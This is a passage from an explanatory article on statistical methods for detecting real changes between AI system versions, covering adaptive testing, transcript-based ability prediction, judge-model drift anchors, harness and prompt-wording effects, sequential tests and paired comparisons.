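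An adaptive test based on the Rasch model skips easy items for a strong system because the model infers performance on easy items from performance on hard ones. A system that solves half the items at difficulty 3 should almost never fail an item at difficulty −2. The inference fails if an update damages a basic skill or makes the system misread simple requests.

Even when a model is tested on easy items, its estimated ability may barely reflect a regression on them. Li and colleagues describe two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The model that did better on hard items had an estimated ability of 1.2, while the one that did better on easy items had an estimated ability of 0.6. If the first model were an update of the second, a reader who saw only these estimates would see a gain and miss the losses on easy items.

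Evaluators can use content quotas to keep easy items in the test. At each step, they give the most informative item from the stratum furthest below its quota. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of balancing, although the procedure they describe selects items only by how informative they are. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule to select a fixed subset of a benchmark. They sort the items into four groups by difficulty and take one item from each group in turn.

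A quota can only draw on items that are still in the bank. Spagliardi and colleagues first discard items on which nearly all models had the same result, ATLAS removes items with average accuracy above 95%, and Dynamic Boundary Evaluation drops items that were not borderline for any reference model. These filters make sense for estimating ability, but they remove the items on which a failure would be most surprising. An evaluator who wants to detect such failures should store the discarded easy items separately.

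Another remedy is to reserve part of the test for random probes, which are items drawn at random from the whole original set or from real requests, regardless of how much information they provide about ability. Unlike quotas, probes can reveal a regression in a group that nobody thought to define. ATLAS's random choice among the five most informative items does not serve this purpose, because the choice is still limited to informative items.

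Either remedy adds back many of the items that adaptive testing saves. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 99% to 90%, an evaluator needs about 100 easy items per version, more than ATLAS's average test length on any of its benchmarks. Detecting a fall to 96% takes about 420. The extra items also need their own score, so that a gain on hard items can't cancel a loss on easy ones.

### What correct solutions reveal

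When a test has saturated and harder items are not ready, evaluators still have the transcripts, which record how each system reached its answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, examines whether transcripts can predict performance on harder items.

The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as references for the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. They measured each model's true ability on the remaining items, which they withheld from the prediction methods. They gave the methods only correct solutions to up to 100 saturated items in each of four domains: science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The main test covered 16 target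 models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026.

The most accurate method was pairwise judging. A judge model reads two correct solutions to the same item and decides which came from the more capable system. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. If the judge prefers the new model in w of n comparisons with a reference model, the log odds are

L = ln[(w + 1) / (n − w + 1)]

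Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities are known, show how strongly L responds to a difference in ability. If k is that response, then

Ability of new model ≈ ability of reference model + L / k

For example, suppose the judge prefers the new model in 70 of 100 comparisons with a reference model of ability 1.0. L is then 0.83, and if k is 0.8, the estimate is 1.0 + 0.83 / 0.8 = 2.04. The method averages such estimates over reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge is more reliable.

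The baseline had only the scores. All the solutions were correct, so the scores could not distinguish the target models, and the baseline gave each one the average ability of the reference models. The table shows the average squared errors:

| Domain | Score-only baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
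| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the overall squared error by a factor of 5.3, so the typical error in ability fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5. In a test that also penalised unstable predictions, the improvement was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. Scoring one transcript at a time, or using features such as length and wording, worked much less well.

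The baseline is also easy to beat because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. In coding, the models' average ability rose from −0.9 in early 2025 to 0.3 in late 2025 and 1.3 in early 2026. Adding the first rise to the late-2025 average gives a prediction of about 1.5 for every model in early 2026, with an average squared error of about 0.14. That matches pairwise judging's result for coding, though the comparison is rough because these abilities include the easier items. In late 2025, however, the models differed so much that no single prediction could have had an error below about 0.6. The transcripts therefore seem to contain information about individual models beyond the general trend.

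Some of that information is in parts of the transcript that outsiders often can't see. When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, the squared error in coding rose from 0.18 to 0.62. Even without visible reasoning, pairwise judging beat the baseline in coding on all six commercial models they tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The judge may also reward the appearance of ability. In a physics example, it rated a long derivation above a short answer and missed a mistake in the derivation. A developer could exploit this by training a model to explain itself more thoroughly. A capable model that answers briefly might also look weak.

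Pairwise judging failed most clearly on the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. With reference models from late 2024, it underestimated the mathematical ability of five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Their average squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text still left an error of 3.37, so the extra text accounted for only part of it. The relationship between how a solution looked and the ability of the model that wrote it had changed.

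Greater ability alone doesn't seem to cause such failures, since the error in the main test did not grow as target models moved further beyond the strongest reference model. The risk comes from systems that work in a new way. An evaluator can't calibrate the method for such a system until the abilities of some similar models are known, and measuring those abilities takes items that the models don't all solve. Transcripts can therefore keep a saturated test useful while systems change gradually, but evaluators still need harder items.

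A high estimate for a new kind of system is a good reason to test further, but a low one is poor evidence that a dangerous capability is absent. The early-2025 error was of the kind that would make a system look safer than it was. Before relying on a low estimate, an evaluator should test the system on at least a small set of unsaturated items to check whether the prediction holds.

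## Telling a change in the system from a change in the test

The judge that compares transcripts is a language model, which its provider may update between tests. The harness, the wording of the prompts and the amount of computation allowed can change too. Any such change in the test can look like a change in the system, as happened in NAEP's 1986 reading assessment, or hide a real one.

Suppose a system answers 80% of a test's prompts acceptably and its successor only 75%. The old judge marks every answer correctly. Before the successor's test, the provider updates the judge, which now also passes one in five unacceptable answers. If p is the true share of acceptable answers, t is the share of those that the judge passes, and f is the share of unacceptable answers that it passes, then

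Score = tp + f(1 − p)

For the successor, this is 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 80%. The judge's greater leniency on these answers adds five points, which hides the five-point decline.

| | Old judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 80% | 84% |
| Successor | 75% | 80% |

The evaluator has published 80% twice, once with each judge, but either column alone would show the decline. An evaluator who stored the old system's answers can rescore them with the updated judge and find the 84% without rerunning the system. With the updated judge, the decline is four points instead of five, because the score changes by only t − f, or 0.8, times any change in p.

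### Anchors for a judge model

Many companies have a judge model score their product's answers continuously and alert staff when the average score falls. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the product or the judge has changed. The evaluator sets aside a fixed group of prompts with stored answers and human ratings. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one of the stored answers, and the evaluator compares the gap between that score and the human rating with the average gap at the start. The stored answers stay the same even if the product gets worse, so only a change in the judge can shift the average gap.

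The evaluator runs one alarm on the product's scores and another on the anchors, and combines them with a guard window of W items:

- If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is "no change".
- If the anchor alarm sounds alone, before the product alarm or within W items after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the product alarm sounds and the anchor alarm does not follow within W items, the verdict is "system".

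The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may sound first.

Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 items, built from real answers that people had rated, with a change after item 300. In one experiment, the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro received a stricter scoring prompt. The evaluator had 200 anchors, checked one after every five items and used a window of 300. Each alarm had at most a 10% chance of ever sounding falsely. The table shows the verdicts on chatbot answers, with 60 runs per row:

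| What changed | Verdict "no change" | Verdict "system" | Verdict "judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| System only | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| Judge only | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 53 |

The rule identified the judge change in 110 of 120 runs, but it missed 17 of the 60 cases where only the system declined. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the stricter prompt changed scores more, and the rule identified the judge change in all 120 runs.

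Detecting a subtler change takes many anchors. When Gemini 3.5 Flash, a slightly more lenient judge, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the anchor alarm detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each. The rule never classified this switch as a change in the system, but Li points out that the product alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could not have triggered it.

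Li's proofs show that if only the system changes, the chance of wrongly attributing the change to the judge is at most 10%. They also show which settings make the opposite error rarer, but give no upper limit on its probability. With too few anchors and a short window, the rule attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. The proofs therefore don't support Li's description of the method as a guarantee that judge changes are never silently attributed to the system.

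If both the system and the judge have changed, the rule is designed to return "judge". In the opening example, the product alarm would probably stay silent because the score does not move, while the anchor alarm would eventually sound. The evaluator would then know that the two published scores are not comparable, but would have to score both systems' answers with the same judge to find the decline.

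### Judge changes that an average misses

In October 2026, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They registered their plans in advance and had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, drawn from machine learning conference submissions. They used 48 proposals as anchors and up to 300 others as a larger pool. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores:

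| Judge update | Shift on anchors | Shift on larger pool | Share of top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Two of the three updates made the judge more lenient, so newer judges are not always stricter, but three updates are too few to show how judges usually change. Some of the turnover in the top 30% of proposals would occur even if the same judge scored them twice. Switching to the new version raised turnover above that level by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

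Gemma's small average shift hides large changes in opposite directions. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. An alarm that tracks only the average gap, as Li's does, could miss such an update. Evaluators can track weak and strong answers separately, but they then need more anchors.

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the scoring prompt restored part of the lost spread in scores. On code reviews, the new version still separated good work from bad. An evaluator therefore has to check a judge on the same task and with the same prompt as the real test.

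Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before anyone relies on a new version:

1. If more than half of the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates sound anchors from flawed ones, do not use it.
2. If the two versions' rankings differ more than two runs of one version do, rescore the old answers with the new judge or keep the old judge.
3. If more than 10% of anchors cross the pass mark, use the anchors to convert scores from one version to the other.

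The researchers settled the thresholds after seeing some of their results, so a later test, in which the judge changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, is better evidence. On the anchors, the new judge was 0.45 SD stricter and 12.5% of proposals crossed the pass mark, so under the audit's rules, scores needed conversion. The anchors showed the direction of the change but understated its size, since the shift on the larger pool was 0.73 SD and 33% of proposals crossed. Conversion reduced that to 19%.

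The second step may also be stricter than its designers intended. In all three open-model updates, rankings agreed less between versions than between repeated runs, so the audit would require rescoring even after the Qwen update, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a uniform shift.

### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, received two scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

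ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model spends on thinking:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one in the Provider Adapter. The benchmark is therefore saturated for Astra only in the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who used that harness alone could miss a large loss of ability that would show up in the Standard harness.

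Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, 55 points of the 92-point difference remain. The other 37 came with the switch to a different harness, although Astra's best run on that harness also used a lower effort setting.

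Sol's score depended on the harness too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them. The higher figure benefits OpenAI, but it may also better reflect what customers get, because OpenAI uses these settings in its products. The official harness gives a fairer comparison between companies. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. To measure progress between versions, an evaluator should run both versions in the same harness at the same effort, or in both the old and new harnesses if the new version needs a new one.

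### The wording of the questions

Evaluators often revise prompts between editions to make them clearer. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured how much wording can affect results. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and had a language model reword every problem in many ways, such as adding a persona or turning statements into questions. A second model discarded rewordings that changed the correct answer, which left about 20 per problem. Eight open models then answered each version once, and a separate model judged the answers.

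Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording. For 38.2% of the problems, it succeeded on every wording, and for 99.2% it succeeded on at least one. Across all models and benchmarks, the average gap between those last two percentages was 74.7 points.

The extremes exaggerate the effect of a single change of wording. If a model had an independent 5% chance of failing each of 20 rewordings of a problem it had originally solved, its score would fall from 93.4% to about 33% when it had to solve all 20 to get credit. Strong models also lose more than they gain partly because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points.

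No person checked whether the rewordings kept the same answer or whether the judge marked the responses correctly. Thakur and colleagues tried other language models in these roles. The average share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in some rewording fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%, while the ranking of models by fragility hardly changed. So the language models used in these roles roughly agree with each other, but they may make the same mistakes. The most damaging type of rewording, which breaks a problem into a series of questions, turned 48.9% of correct answers into incorrect ones. In the paper's example, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The paper shortens that rewording, so readers can't check whether it kept all the measurements.

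The study is good evidence that wording affects individual results, but its exact rates are uncertain. An evaluator comparing two versions should give both the same wording. Averaging each version's results over the same several wordings also reduces the risk that a gain applies to only one wording.

### Checking after every release

Even when the judge, harness and wording stay fixed, testing every new release produces false alarms, just as testing many strata does, because each test is another chance for noise to cross the limit. The same happens when an evaluator checks a growing stream of results after every item. Li simulated the common practice of running a test at the 5% significance level on the most recent anchor results after each new observation. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

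An anytime-valid test keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a set limit, however often the evaluator looks. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a betting game. Suppose a system normally fails 10% of items, and the evaluator wants to know whether the rate has risen to 20%. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 2 after each failure and by 8/9 after each success. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

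0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

If the failure rate has not changed, the bets make no profit on average, and a theorem by Jean Ville shows that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Setting the alarm at 20 therefore limits the total risk of a false alarm to 5%. If the failure rate has doubled, the stake grows by about 4.5% per item and typically reaches 20 after about 70 items.

The simple version is slow to detect a late change. After 300 items with no change, the stake would typically have shrunk to about 1/60,000, and it would then need over 300 items at the higher failure rate to reach 20. Li adjusts the size of each bet to the evidence so far. On chatbot answers, the anchor alarm went off in only 3% of unchanged streams, and it took a median of 370 items to detect the stricter prompt.

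*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this approach to audits in which a person chooses each new prompt based on earlier results. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applies it to rankings that evaluators inspect after each full run of a benchmark. Neither kind of test identifies the cause of a change. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), the cause may be the users' prompts, the model, its tools or the rules that govern refusals.

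### Comparing versions on the same items

If two versions of a system take separate samples of items, one may get an easier set by chance. When both take the same items, difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels in the difference. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) compared 1,653 pairs of models, analyzing the same scores with and without pairing them by item. It found 54 significant differences with pairing and none without.

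Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how many shared items a comparison needs. For success rates p_A and p_B, with a correlation ρ between the two versions' results,

V = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]

N ≈ 7.85 × V / (p_A − p_B)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, V is 0.327:

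N ≈ 7.85 × 0.327 / 0.05² ≈ 1,028 items

If each version were tested on a separate sample, each would need 1,471 items, or 2,942 in total. The correlation of 0.30 implies churn of about 33%, meaning that the two versions disagree on about 33% of items. If they disagreed on only 10%, about 310 shared items would be enough.

Some standard sample-size calculators can mislead. Kotawala shows that multiplying the sample size from the program G*Power by 1 − ρ gives 515 items, half the correct number. Related items also carry less information than the formula assumes. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, rising to 6 when the analysis allowed for similar results within each subject.

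Pairing works only if the evaluator keeps every item's result, a practice *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. Those results also show which items improved and which got worse, which the average difference can hide.

### The order of the checks

1. **Rerun the reference model.** Test a frozen older system under all the current conditions. If its score has moved by more than repeated runs normally vary, the test has changed. In the opening example, the old system's score rises from 80% to 84%.
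2. **Check the judge anchors.** Have the current judge score the stored answers and compare the results with the human ratings, separately for good and bad answers. In the example, the judge still passes all the good answers but now also passes 20% of the bad ones. Score both systems' answers with the same judge.
3. **Hold the harness fixed.** Give both versions the same tools, memory, prompt wording and computing budget. If the reference model's score has moved but the anchors have not, look for the cause here first.
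4. **Interpret the difference.** Compare the two versions item by item, in total and in each stratum. In the example, the updated judge gives 84% and 80%. Dividing the four-point gap by t − f = 0.8, which the evaluator can estimate from the anchors, recovers the true decline of five points.
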